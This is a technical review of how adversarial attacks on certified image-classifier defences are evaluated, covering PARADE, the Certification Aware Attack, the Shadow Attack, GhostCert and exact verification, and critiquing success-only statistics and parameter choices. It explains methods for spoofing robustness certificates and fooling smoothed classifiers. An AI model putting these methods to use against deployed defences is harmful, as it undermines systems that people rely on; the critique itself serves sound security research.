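Dimitrov and colleagues deserve credit for including the 95th percentile, which partly answers this objection. But 5% of the attacks, or 25 out of 500, still lie above it. The number may be smaller, because the published means are hard to explain unless they cover only the attacks that fooled f. At R', there could be as few as 50 such attacks, with two or three above the 95th percentile.

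The table doesn't give the maximum, and it can't be worked out from the published numbers. For MNIST ConvSmall, for example, the mean is 0.16 and the 95th percentile is 0.44. If strengths followed a bell curve with these two values, the best of 50 attacks would average about 0.54 of PARADE's strength and the best of 500 about 0.68. But that curve would also give about one attack in six a negative radius, so it is a poor fit. An exponential distribution, with many weak attacks and a long tail of strong ones, matches the two values about as well, since with a mean of 0.16 its 95th percentile would be 0.48. The best of 50 attacks would then average 0.72 and the best of 500 would average 1.09, slightly stronger than PARADE.

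These are rough estimates, since the published values are averages over images. On CIFAR-10 ConvBig, where the mean is 0.25 and the 95th percentile is 0.37, individual attacks would need a very unusual distribution to match PARADE. On the two convolutional MNIST networks, the best individual attack could quite easily match it.

Finding the best attack would take little computation. An evaluator could rank 500 attacks using 100 noisy copies of each, which takes 50,000 passes through f, half as many as one certificate based on 100,000 copies. The evaluator should then certify only the winner, using fresh noise. Each certificate has up to a 0.5% chance of giving too large a radius at the setting used here, so if all 500 attacks were certified, two or three radii could be too large, and picking the largest would tend to select one of them.

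The methods also differ in how much computation they use. An individual attack takes a single PGD run, while PARADE takes many attacks and several rounds of verification. Dimitrov and colleagues give no runtimes for the smoothing experiment. A fairer baseline would use the same time as PARADE to run more individual attacks, rank them on g and keep the best. If PARADE still did better, its advantage would have to come from where it places its points rather than from extra computation.

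### Choosing the noise level after the attack

The noise level σ is part of the defence, and a defender normally fixes it before any attack. Salman and colleagues certify with the same σ they used in training unless they state otherwise. By that convention, every attack in the PARADE experiment would target a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.15.

Dimitrov and colleagues instead pick the σ that gives PARADE its largest R_adv, then use that σ to measure all the methods. The following invented example shows how this choice can affect the comparison. The percentages are the shares of noisy copies that get the wrong class, and are treated as exact.

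| σ | PARADE's vote | PARADE's R_adv | Individual attack's vote | Individual attack's R_adv | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 80% | 0.126 | 75% | 0.101 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.169 | 60% | 0.063 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.127 | 52% | 0.025 | 0.20 |

PARADE's R_adv is largest at σ = 0.25, so the published ratio would be 0.38, a 2.7-fold advantage for PARADE. At the training noise level, the ratio would be 0.80, a 1.3-fold advantage. If each method used its own best σ, the ratio would be 0.101/0.169, or 0.60.

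The chosen σ cannot give the individual attack a higher ratio than it would have if each method used its own best σ. It could, however, give a higher or lower ratio than a fixed σ would. In the example, fixing σ at 0.50 would have made PARADE look even better.

The stated reason for not tuning σ for each attack is that it would take too much computation. This is true of a full search, since certifying 500 attacks at five noise levels with 100,000 copies each would take 250 million passes per image. But a fair comparison doesn't need a full search, because fixing σ at 0.15 for all attacks requires no tuning and gives them the same defence to beat. Reporting the ratios at three or four fixed values of σ would show whether the ranking depends on it.

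The other setting, α, matters much less. Dimitrov and colleagues use α = 0.005 and attribute the value to Cohen and colleagues, whose default is 0.001. When the top class gets 90% of 100,000 votes, using 0.005 instead of 0.001 increases the certified radius by about 0.2%.

### The ceiling from finite sampling

Even if all n noisy copies of an image get the same label, the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

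R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

At α = 0.005, this is about 3.9σ for 100,000 copies, 2.6σ for 1,000 and 1.6σ for 100. Dimitrov and colleagues do not state how many copies they used.

In principle, a ceiling on R_adv would work against PARADE. Two attacks that both won every vote would have the same R_adv, even if one was much deeper inside the adversarial region, so the ratio would move towards 1. R_adv can't reach the ceiling in this experiment because it is at most a third of R. Since R can't exceed 3.9σ, R_adv can't exceed about 1.3σ, as long as both radii come from the same classifier and use 100,000 copies.

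Because of the ceiling, the sample size can still affect which images stay in, as well as the precision of the scores. Suppose σ is 0.15 and g is so confident about an image that its true radius is 0.75, with R' at 0.85. R' is only 13% larger than the true radius, but 100,000 copies can certify at most 0.58, so R' appears to be 46% too large and the image is excluded. The main text's description "robust" is accurate for images like this one. At this σ, no image with an R' above about 0.77 can pass the test with 100,000 copies, and the limit falls to about 0.51 with 1,000 copies.

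### Attacking the smoothed classifier directly

All the attacks in the table target f, and none of them uses g's votes during the search. Salman and colleagues had already published an attack on g itself in 2019. With m samples of Gaussian noise δ₁, …, δₘ added to the current image x', and F(x' + δᵢ)_y for the probability that the network gives the correct class y on each copy, the attack runs PGD on

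J(x') = −log( (1/m) · Σ F(x' + δᵢ)_y )

The attack follows the gradient that increases J. It reuses the same noise samples at every step, which seems to make the search more stable.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm makes a large difference. Suppose there are two noisy copies, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.001 on the other. The second copy is already misclassified, so the attack needs to change the classification of the first. Reducing 0.9 to 0.4 could do that, while reducing 0.001 to 0.0001 has no effect on either classification. If the attack averages the losses of the copies, as Cohen and colleagues suggested, the useless change raises the objective by 1.15 and the useful one by only 0.41. With J, the increases are 0.001 for the useless change and 0.81 for the useful one.

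Salman and colleagues tested the attack with 20 steps on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. It was weaker than ordinary PGD on f with one noise sample per step but became stronger with more, and the improvement levelled off at around 128 samples. Ordinary attacks on f therefore have some effect on g, but stronger attacks are available. The gap may be modest at some distances. One reviewer, in the reviews published with the paper by the NeurIPS (2019) conference, complained that the two attacks looked similar on the plot at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 because 50% and 62.5% accuracy were so close together.

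The difference between f and g also affects training. Salman and colleagues found that training on ordinary attacks against f gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than training on attacks against g. An example that fools the base network does not necessarily fool the smoothed one.

Dimitrov and colleagues cite this attack and explain that their setting is different, because they create examples on f and only then evaluate them on g. This is reasonable if the question is how well attacks transfer. An attacker may have a copy of the base network without knowing that the defender adds noise, or how much, so a competing attack that optimises against g would use information PARADE lacks. But the same argument would rule out choosing σ by looking at PARADE's results on g. It also means the experiment can show that PARADE's examples transfer better than typical PGD examples, but not that they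 are strong attacks on smoothed classifiers in general.

Including the direct attack would require a small change, because the published version is designed only to make the correct class less likely, while a large R_adv requires one particular wrong class to win most of the votes. The evaluator could replace y with that wrong class and reduce J instead of increasing it, keeping the image within R' of the original. Because R_adv rises with the wrong class's share of the votes, this attack would optimise almost exactly what the table measures.

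It would also need little computation. Twenty steps with 128 noise samples take 2,560 forward and 2,560 backward passes. Running 500 PGD attacks on f for 20 steps each would take 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes, not counting verification.

If the direct attack's R_adv were five times PARADE's, then PARADE would be only the best of several weak methods, and a defender worried about smoothed classifiers could ignore it. If the two were about equal, PARADE would have found nearly the strongest points in the ball without using g, which would be much more impressive than beating the mean PGD attack. It would also support the idea that an attacker can use a verifier's bounds on f to find places where noise does not help the defender.

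## Failed attacks, abstentions and averages over successes only

The Certification Aware Attack, which Cullen and colleagues published in 2024, looks for a misclassified image as close as possible to the original. Unlike the attacks in the PARADE experiment, it uses the smoothed classifier's votes and computes a certificate from them at every step. A failed attack produces no distance, and Cullen and colleagues leave failures out of most of their measures. A mean or median taken only over the inputs on which an attack succeeds is a success-only statistic. It can make an attack look stronger when the attack fails on difficult images, because those images are left out of the calculation.

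### How certificates guide the search

At each point it visits, the attack computes the smoothed classifier's prediction and certified radius. While the prediction is still correct, no adversarial example can lie within that radius, so a shorter step cannot reach one. The attack moves in the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two classes, far enough to land slightly outside every ball certified so far for the correct label. Lower and upper limits on the step size override this rule where necessary.

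Once the classifier certifies a wrong label, the attack starts to shrink the change to the image. Every point within the certified radius has the same wrong label, so the attack can move back towards the original by nearly that radius and still succeed. For example, if the current point is 2.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.3, a 5% safety margin gives a step of 0.285. The attack moves to a distance of 1.715, certifies the new point and repeats. The steps get shorter near the boundary, where the radius falls towards zero. The attack keeps the first wrong class it finds, even if another one lies closer to the original.

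Cullen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces a wrong label with a certified radius above zero, so an abstention counts as a failure. They reason that an operator would probably inspect an input that came without a certificate.

### Five measures and the main results

Cullen and colleagues use five measures:

- The success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds.
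- The smallest-attack share is how often the attack finds the closest adversarial example of all the attacks tested.
- The median distance covers successes only.
- The median excess over the certificate also covers successes only. If r is the attack's distance and C is the original image's certified radius, the excess is (r − C)/C. It can't fall below zero, and 100% means that the attack needed twice the certified radius.
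- The median time includes the time taken to compute certificates. The caption of the results table restricts it to successes, but an appendix says that it covers all tested images.

The table compares the new attack (N) with PGD (P), which also targets the smoothed classifier here.

| Dataset and σ | Success, N / P | Smallest attack, N / P | Median distance, N / P | Median excess, N / P | Median time in seconds, N / P |
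|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 73% / 19% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 97% / 3% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 87% / 4% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 92% / 3% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 84% / 13% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
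| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 63% / 35% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack's median distance is 7% to 15% shorter than PGD's, and the attack is 1.7 to 6 times as fast. These results are good evidence for the method because the two attacks' success rates are within three percentage points of each other, so failures can hardly explain the differences.

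The other competing attacks had larger median distances than the new attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack had median distances of 32 and 33 on ImageNet. DeepFool, which is designed for speed, took 2.9 seconds per ImageNet image at σ = 1.0. It succeeded on 71% of the images, a higher rate than the new attack, but its median distance was 4.98.

AutoAttack's distances probably reflect its settings more than how small a perturbation it can find. *The Certification Paradox* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, let AutoAttack search within five times the certified radius. A perturbation at that limit exceeds the certified radius by 400%, and the published excesses for AutoAttack ranged from 338% to 495%. AttackBench avoids this problem by searching for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each image.

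### Counting the failures on ImageNet

ImageNet at σ = 1.0 is the hardest row to interpret. The new attack's median distance is 58% shorter than PGD's, but the new attack failed on 48% of images and PGD on only 9%.

A median taken over successes only can make the stronger attack look weaker, as an invented example shows. Attacks A and B succeed on the same five of 11 images, at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. A fails on the other six, while B succeeds on five of them, at 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. B is at least as good as A on every image, but its success-only median is 2.4 and A's is 1.4.

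One remedy is to assign each failure an infinite distance and take the median over all images. In the example, B's overall median is 3.0, and A has no finite median because it fails on more than half the images.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the new attack succeeds on 52% of images and PGD on 91%. If failures rank above every successful distance, the new attack's median over all images is at about the 96th percentile of its successful distances (50/52), and PGD's is at the 55th (50/91). PGD's overall median must therefore be close to its published median of 3.42. The new attack's 96th percentile is unknown. If it is twice the attack's published median of 1.43, or 2.86, the new attack has the shorter overall median. If it is three times that median, or 4.29, PGD does. The published medians alone don't show which attack has the shorter overall median.

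The new attack succeeds on only about 57% as many images as PGD, so PGD must lead at long distances, from about the 57th percentile of its own successes onward. The new attack may well lead at short distances. Cullen and colleagues also plot the share of images successfully attacked within each distance, as AttackBench does, and those curves are a much better guide than the medians.

Because the new attack is faster, an evaluator could save time by running it on every image and then running PGD only on the 48% where it failed. This would succeed on at least 91% of images. If the typical times held for the images passed to PGD, it would take about 29 seconds per image, compared with 50 for PGD alone.

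### Which images each attack beat

The published medians also give a rough idea of which images each attack succeeded on. Dividing the median distance by one plus the median excess gives an estimate of the certified radius for a typical success. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, this is 1.43/2.57 = 0.56 for the new attack and 3.42/2.88 = 1.19 for PGD. These figures are approximate because a ratio of medians generally differs from the median of the ratios.

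The next table repeats it for every setting. The last three rows come from a separate test on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii.

| Setting | Success, N / P | Typical certified radius among successes, N / P |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 1.11 / 1.11 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 1.17 / 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.53 / 0.53 |
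| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 0.56 / 1.19 |
| MACER, σ = 0.25 | 100% / 100% | 0.034 / 0.034 |
| MACER, σ = 0.5 | 77% / 95% | 0.037 / 0.072 |
| MACER, σ = 1.0 | 59% / 98% | 0.011 / 0.087 |

Where the two attacks succeed about equally often, the typical radii are almost identical, which suggests that the approximation works. Where PGD succeeds much more often, the images it succeeds on have larger certificates. These images are provably harder to attack at short range, so including them raises PGD's median distance.

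This seems to explain most of the gap on ImageNet at σ = 1.0. In multiples of the certified radius, the typical distance is 2.57 for the new attack and 2.88 for PGD, so the new attack's lead is about 11% rather than 58%.

On the MACER network at σ = 1.0, the two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders. The new attack has the shorter median distance (1.38 against 2.86), but PGD has the smaller median excess (3,201% against 12,654%). The certified radii on this network are so small that even a modest distance is many times larger. PGD's additional successes are on images with larger certified radii. They raise its median distance but probably lower its median excess, because the excess is divided by the certified radius.

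Neither measure shows which attack is better on the images where both succeed. Calculating the medians over those images, and reporting the success rates alongside them, would show this without new experiments.

### An unclear denominator

The smallest-attack share compares attacks on the same image, which should make it the fairest of the five measures. For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, however, the paper reports 54% for the new attack in the text but 63% in the table.

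It is also unclear what the 63% and the text's 54% are percentages of. The text refers to images "able to be attacked", which suggests images on which at least one attack succeeded. PGD alone succeeded on 91% of all images, so 63% of the attackable images would be at least 57% of all images. The new attack can't have found the smallest attack on that many, because it succeeded on only 52%. The 54% would be possible, since 54% of 91% is 49%.

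The printed formula seems to count only the images on which every attack succeeded. This fits the 63%, but DeepFool succeeded on only 9% of MNIST images at σ = 0.5. The new attack's 73% there would be a share of at most 9% of the images. The formula also gives a failed attack a distance of zero, which would make every failure the smallest attack. The actual calculation can't have worked that way, because Carlini–Wagner failed on 44% of ImageNet images at σ = 1.0 and its share is 0%.

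The abstract's main claim, that the new attack produces the smallest adversarial examples "74% more often" than comparable attacks, may depend on this measure, but the abstract doesn't show the calculation. The new attack's nine smallest-attack shares average 75%, or 74% if 54% replaces 63%. If the claim comes from this average, it should say that the new attack was the smallest 74% of the time.

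### Tuning and the authors' defence

Cullen and colleagues were aware of the problem with success-only medians. The 2023 version concedes that its comparison is "not strictly a like-for-like comparison" because each attack succeeds on a different set of images. The 2024 version has three safeguards:

1. It divides distances by the certified radius to allow for differences in difficulty.
2. It tests many settings for the new attack, PGD and Carlini–Wagner.
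3. For each of the three attacks, it picks the setting with the smallest median excess among those that succeed on more than 90% of images. If no setting does, it picks the one with the highest success rate.

They also plot the smallest average excess that each attack can reach at a given success rate, and report that the new attack is ahead of PGD and Carlini–Wagner at every rate it reaches, by over 30 percentage points on ImageNet. This plot is probably the strongest evidence for the new attack on ImageNet, because it compares attacks at the same success rate instead of comparing one at 52% with one at 91%. However, two attacks with the same success rate may still have succeeded on different images.

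The 90% rule works well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 it chooses the two attacks' settings by different criteria. The new attack never reached 90%, so its setting is the one with the most successes. PGD did reach 90%, so its setting is the one with the smallest excess above that level. A PGD setting with 52% success might have had a much shorter median distance.

Cullen and colleagues also tuned the new attack more extensively than the others. They tried 60 combinations of settings for it, ten for PGD and seven for Carlini–Wagner. Some difference is natural, because the new attack has three settings and the others have one each, but trying more combinations gives more chances of a lucky result. On ImageNet, they aimed to tune each attack on 500 images, but could use only 50 for PGD and Carlini–Wagner because those attacks took so long. With 50 images, a success rate near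 91% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which makes it easy to pick the wrong setting.

Comparing the two versions shows what tuning did to PGD. The 2023 version used one fixed step size on each dataset.

| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | Success, N / P | Median distance, N / P | Reduction in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 version | 40% / 46% | 1.10 / 1.68 | 35% |
| 2024 version | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 58% |

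PGD's success rate and median distance both doubled. The new attack's lead over PGD, measured by the median distance over successes only, grew as PGD began to succeed on nearly every image. The networks may have differed between versions, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

Success-only medians can also favour PGD over the new attack. On MNIST at σ = 1.0 in the 2023 version, the new attack succeeded on every image with a median distance of 2.46, while PGD succeeded on 68% with a median of 2.19. PGD's median was lower because it left out the almost one third of images on which PGD failed.

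The headline figures also changed. The 2023 abstract claimed smaller perturbations "more than twice as frequently as any prior approach", a reduction of up to 34% in the median, and 90% less computing time than attacks like PGD. The 2024 abstract claims smaller perturbations 74% more often and a reduction of more than 10%. The 10% figure is more reliable because the reductions average 11% on MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10, the datasets where success rates were similar.

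### Spoofed certificates and the Shadow Attack

Averages of spoofed certificate radii have the same problem, because a failed attack has no spoofed radius to include. Abstentions matter more here, since an attack can make the classifier abstain, which prevents the right answer but produces no certificate.

The Shadow Attack of 2020 set the pattern for reporting. The attack adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the altered image and adjusts the alteration until the network gives most copies the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies and 300 steps, which took 120,000 forward and backward passes for each target class.

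On CIFAR-10, the less constrained version of the attack always succeeded on images where the classifier did not abstain, and a version limited to greyscale changes succeeded on 98.5%. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii were larger on average than those of natural images, but their table shows this in only five of seven settings. The exceptions are ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and at σ = 1.0, where the spoofed average was 0.64 and the natural one 1.04.

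They treated abstention differently when they attacked networks certified with interval bounds, counting an attack as failed if the network mislabelled the altered image without a certificate. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the networks certified a wrong label on an average of 33% of attacked images across nine small models, slightly more than the 28% of natural images on which they certified the right label.

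### GhostCert

GhostCert is designed to get the same result with smaller changes. It uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions and picks the five that overlap most with the parts the classifier relies on. It then runs a PGD-style attack on noisy copies of the image, changing only the pixels in those regions.

Vo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against three smoothed defences:

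- a single ResNet-50 network
- an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks
- DensePure, which removes noise from the image before classifying it

For each defence and noise level, the evaluation used 100 images that the defence classified correctly and certified. The images can therefore differ between noise levels, which may partly explain changes in the success rate from one level to the next.

GhostCert had ℓ2 distortion budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The baselines were the original Shadow Attack, with no budget, and a version that Vo and colleagues adapted to obey the same budgets. The original shows what the older attack can do with much more distortion (about 13 in the two illustrated examples), and the bounded version allows a comparison at equal distortion. That comparison still puts the Shadow Attack at some disadvantage, because its designers built it to make large changes.

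Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's untargeted success rate reached about 100%, while the two Shadow versions levelled off at 40%. In targeted attacks, where the classifier must return one chosen wrong class, GhostCert exceeded 80% and the Shadow versions reached just over 20%. With 100 images per setting, these gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, success rates ranged from 30% to 100% for GhostCert and from 30% to 65% for the Shadow versions, depending on the budget.

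The choice of regions matters less than these results might suggest. The extended version of the paper, *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2025), compared the chosen regions with a random half of the pixels on 20 images. At a budget of 10 against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, untargeted attacks succeeded on 90% of images with either choice. Targeted attacks succeeded on six images (30%) with the chosen regions and one (5%) with the random pixels.

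Neither version of the paper reports runtimes or the number of attack steps, and a reader can't estimate them from the published algorithm. The algorithm uses a step size of 0.0001 but rescales the change to the full budget after every step. At a budget of 2, even 1,000 further steps could turn the change by only about three degrees from its initial direction. Either the actual code differs from the published algorithm, or the first step determines nearly all of the final change. In the second case, GhostCert would be very fast, and Vo and colleagues would have had good reason to report its speed.

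### What the average spoofed radius leaves out

Vo and colleagues average the spoofed radius over successful attacks only. Against the single network, GhostCert's averages were larger than those of the Shadow versions. Against DensePure, they were similar or slightly smaller, but GhostCert's success rate was much higher. The smaller averages don't necessarily mean that GhostCert is weaker there, because it may have succeeded with small radii on difficult images where the Shadow Attack failed. Vo and colleagues make a similar point about targeted attacks on the ensemble, noting that the Shadow versions succeeded on very few images in the cases where their radii were as large as GhostCert's.

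Sampling also limits the radii. Certification used 1,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001, so the largest possible radius is about 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Three of the four successful attacks the paper illustrates, including one by the Shadow Attack, have a spoofed radius of 1.23. If σ was 0.5 in these examples, all 1,000 copies got the wrong label in each case, and the radius can't show which attack was stronger. Using more copies would show the difference.

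At the smallest budget, 2, the spoofed radius R_adv can be at most 2 − R, because the altered image must be at least R + R_adv from the original. If R is above 1, the spoofed radius can't match the original one, and if R is 2 or more, the attack can't succeed at all. In the Shadow Attack paper, natural ImageNet images at σ = 1.0 had an average R of 1.04. If GhostCert's images were similar, no attack at this budget could have given about half of them a spoofed radius larger than the original.

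The ratings of how natural the images looked also cover only successful attacks. Vo and colleagues showed people pairs of attacked images, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, using only images on which both attacks had succeeded. On average, 74% chose GhostCert's image as more natural at a budget of 2, and 62% did at a budget of 10.

### Three ways to treat an abstention

With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, the classifier abstains unless one class gets about 550 votes. An attack can therefore end in a spoofed certificate, an abstention or a certificate for the original class. A targeted attack can also end in a certificate for some other wrong class.

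Cullen and colleagues count an abstention as a failure. Vo and colleagues record it separately for targeted attacks and call it denial of service. For untargeted attacks, their main text defines success as misclassification, but the formula in the extended version counts every image "not certified as" its original class as a success, which includes abstentions. Vo and colleagues give no abstention rates for untargeted attacks, so the success rate of about 100% against the ensemble might include many images that received no certificate.

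The table gives their abstention rates for targeted attacks on the single network, with the bounded Shadow Attack (S) first and GhostCert (G) second:

| Budget | σ = 0.25, S / G | σ = 0.5, S / G | σ = 1.0, S / G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% / 8% | 8% / 84% | 9% / 8% |
| 4 | 31% / 20% | 18% / 68% | 18% / 12% |
| 6 | 25% / 16% | 29% / 52% | 23% / 21% |
| 8 | 24% / 4% | 29% / 38% | 35% / 34% |
| 10 | 21% / 2% | 38% / 45% | 39% / 45% |

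An abstention rate is hard to interpret without the success rate. A low abstention rate can mean that the attack had almost no effect, so the classifier kept its original answer, or that it succeeded on nearly every image. GhostCert's 8% at σ = 1.0 and a budget of 2 is probably an example of the first. Its 2% at σ = 0.25 and a budget of 10 probably reflects high success, since Vo and colleagues find that abstentions are rare where success is high.

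The abstention rate also caps the success rate. At σ = 0.5 and a budget of 2, GhostCert could have obtained the target certificate on at most 16% of images, because the classifier abstained on the other 84%. This abstention rate is surprising, since it is only 8% at both the lower and the higher noise level with the same budget, and Vo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Whether 84% abstention is a good result for an attacker depends on the system. If abstentions go to a human reviewer, the attack creates work for the reviewer but no false assurance. If a machine has to act at once, getting no answer may be almost as harmful as getting a wrong one.

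The following invented results for 100 images show how the treatment of abstentions can change the ranking.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class certified | 50 | 70 |
| Abstained | 40 | 5 |
| Original class certified | 10 | 25 |
| Success rate, abstentions included | 90% | 75% |
| Success rate, abstentions excluded | 50% | 70% |
| Average spoofed radius over certified successes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
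| Average spoofed radius over all images, others counted as zero | 0.40 | 0.42 |

A paper could correctly report, under its own definitions, a 90% success rate and an average spoofed radius of 0.80 for A. Only 50 images had spoofed certificates averaging 0.80, but a reader would probably assume that 90 did. B spoofs more certificates than A and has a slightly larger average radius over all images.

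A curve would avoid most of these problems by showing, for every radius r, the share of all 100 images that received a wrong-class certificate of at least r. Failures and abstentions would lower the curve without having to be assigned a radius. A second line could show the abstention rate at each budget.

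## Checking claimed strength against stronger evidence

Every count, distance and radius in these comparisons depends on evidence that some input or region is adversarial, and this evidence varies in strength. For a region, the weakest evidence is an average over sampled images. A statistical lower bound is stronger because it accounts for sampling error, and a proof is stronger still because it covers every image in the region.

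### Regions that are adversarial on average

Dimitrov and colleagues compared regions tested by sampling with proved regions on MNIST ConvBig, using rotation, scaling and shear. For the sampled regions, they extended an older method that looks for adversarial examples that survive such changes, and accepted a region if at least 90% of the images sampled from it fooled the network. This method produced 24 regions, in which 95.5% of images were adversarial on average. PARADE proved 44 regions in the same setting.

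Many regions scored poorly near the original image, which the average did not show. In each sampled region, Dimitrov and colleagues examined a box at the corner nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half the images in this box were adversarial, and nine of those 14 scored 0%.

With three parameters, the corner box fills only 0.1³, or a thousandth, of the region. Even if the network gets every image in the box right, the region's average falls by 0.1 percentage points. A test on 1,000 random images has a 37% chance of including none from the box.

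The corner takes up little of the region's volume, but it matters because it contains the smallest changes to the image. As Dimitrov and colleagues point out, a reader who sees how close the region comes to the original will overestimate the attack's strength. But failures are also most likely in the corner, since the network classifies the original correctly and its answer must change somewhere between the original and the region. The test therefore shows how bad the worst part of a region can be, and a typical part may be much better.

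Any correctly proved region would also pass the 90% sampling test, so the older method's lower count (24 against 44) must come from how it searches for regions, not from proof being the easier standard to meet.

### A guarantee for a distribution of images

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, offer something between a sampled average and a proof. Their attacker can query a classifier but sees only the predicted class. Instead of a single adversarial image, the attacker looks for a noise distribution, centred on an altered image, from which a random draw fools the classifier with at least a chosen probability p. The attack has four steps:

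1. Find an altered image whose noisy copies often fool the classifier.
2. Query the classifier with many noisy copies, count the wrong answers, and compute a lower confidence bound on the success probability.
3. Move the centre towards the decision boundary to make the change smaller, as long as the bound stays at p or above.
4. Draw attack images from the final distribution.

Step 2 resembles CERTIFY's calculation for a smoothed classifier, except that Step 2 counts wrong answers. If 95 of 100 copies fool the classifier, the sampled average is 95%, but the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only about 84%. If 950 of 1,000 copies fool it, the average is the same, but the bound rises to about 92.5%.

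The attacker doesn't have to test the images drawn in step 4. This helps against defences that detect attacks by looking for runs of similar queries, because the defender has never seen the final images. However, the bound assumes the classifier behaves the same way during the attack as it did during the queries.

Failures could still cluster in one part of the distribution, as they did in the corner boxes. This doesn't hurt an attacker who draws images at random from the whole distribution, since only the overall success rate matters. But the bound would be poor evidence that an image stays adversarial under every small rotation.

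The bound's main advantage over a proof is that it can be used on larger networks and datasets. Hong and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet, while Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that the verifiers PARADE relies on can't yet handle networks and datasets of that size.

### How far an attack is from the best possible

For an attack that returns a single image, the strongest check is to compare that image's distance from the original, r, with the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, d*. The attack's excess distance is (r − d*)/d*. AttackBench instead compares attacks with the closest example that any attack found, which may be further away than d*.

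Exact verification can find d*. The tool MIPVerify writes the network as an optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs, and a solver searches for the nearest misclassified input. The closest misclassified input found so far gives an upper limit on d*, and the solver's proof gives a lower limit. When the two limits meet, d* is known exactly.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used MIPVerify to check a group of seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and random noise. They tested about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on nine networks per dataset, under the ℓ∞ norm. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any of the attacks found. They ran the attacks once with strong settings and once with faster ones.

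| Measure | MNIST, strong / faster | CIFAR-10, strong / faster |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess distance | 4.1% / 4.7% | 2.2% / 2.0% |
| Examples less than 1/255 too far | 80% / 78% | 98% / 99% |

The attacks found distances very close to the true minimum, and the stronger settings made almost no difference. The attack distances also predicted the exact ones with an R² of about 0.99 or higher. Marro and Lombardi point out that a consistent 10% overestimate would be harmless for measuring robustness, because the evaluator could correct for it. Correcting for it would not help rank attacks, because an attack that always overestimates by 10% is still 10% worse than the best possible.

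There are two reasons not to expect such small excesses elsewhere. The figures describe the best of seven attacks, and any single attack could at best match them. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which MIPVerify failed to find an exact optimum. If cases that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the true average excess is higher.

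The networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million for a ResNet-50 of the kind used in the GhostCert experiments. Even so, the study took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one for each pair of image and network, while the faster attacks took eight hours in total on a desktop computer. Marro and Lombardi have published the exact distances as the UG100 dataset, so other researchers can measure a new attack's excess over them without repeating the computation.

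### Distributions of critical perturbation sizes

An evaluator can also bound d* from above and below by running a verifier at one perturbation size at a time. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using 100 training and 100 test images and excluding any that a network misclassified. They looked for each image's critical size, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation under which the network provably still classifies the image correctly.

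They tried sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. To save time, they ran queries for two sizes at once. If the verifier proves the larger size safe, the smaller query can stop, and if it finds an adversarial example at the smaller size, the larger query can stop. On average, each training image needed about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time.

In the best case, the result is a proof of robustness at one perturbation size and an adversarial example at a size 0.002 larger. Bosman and colleagues call this difference the verification gap. Timeouts and other failures widened it in 61 of 2,301 cases (2.6%). For some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks they also tried, complete verification needed too much computation to produce reliable distributions.

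For 11 of the 12 MNIST networks, the critical sizes were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of unusually robust images. Those images raise the average distance much more than the median. The full distribution also shows how robustness changes on either side of a chosen ε. For example, two networks may resist attack on the same share of images at ε = 0.02, even though one of them fails on most images at 0.025.

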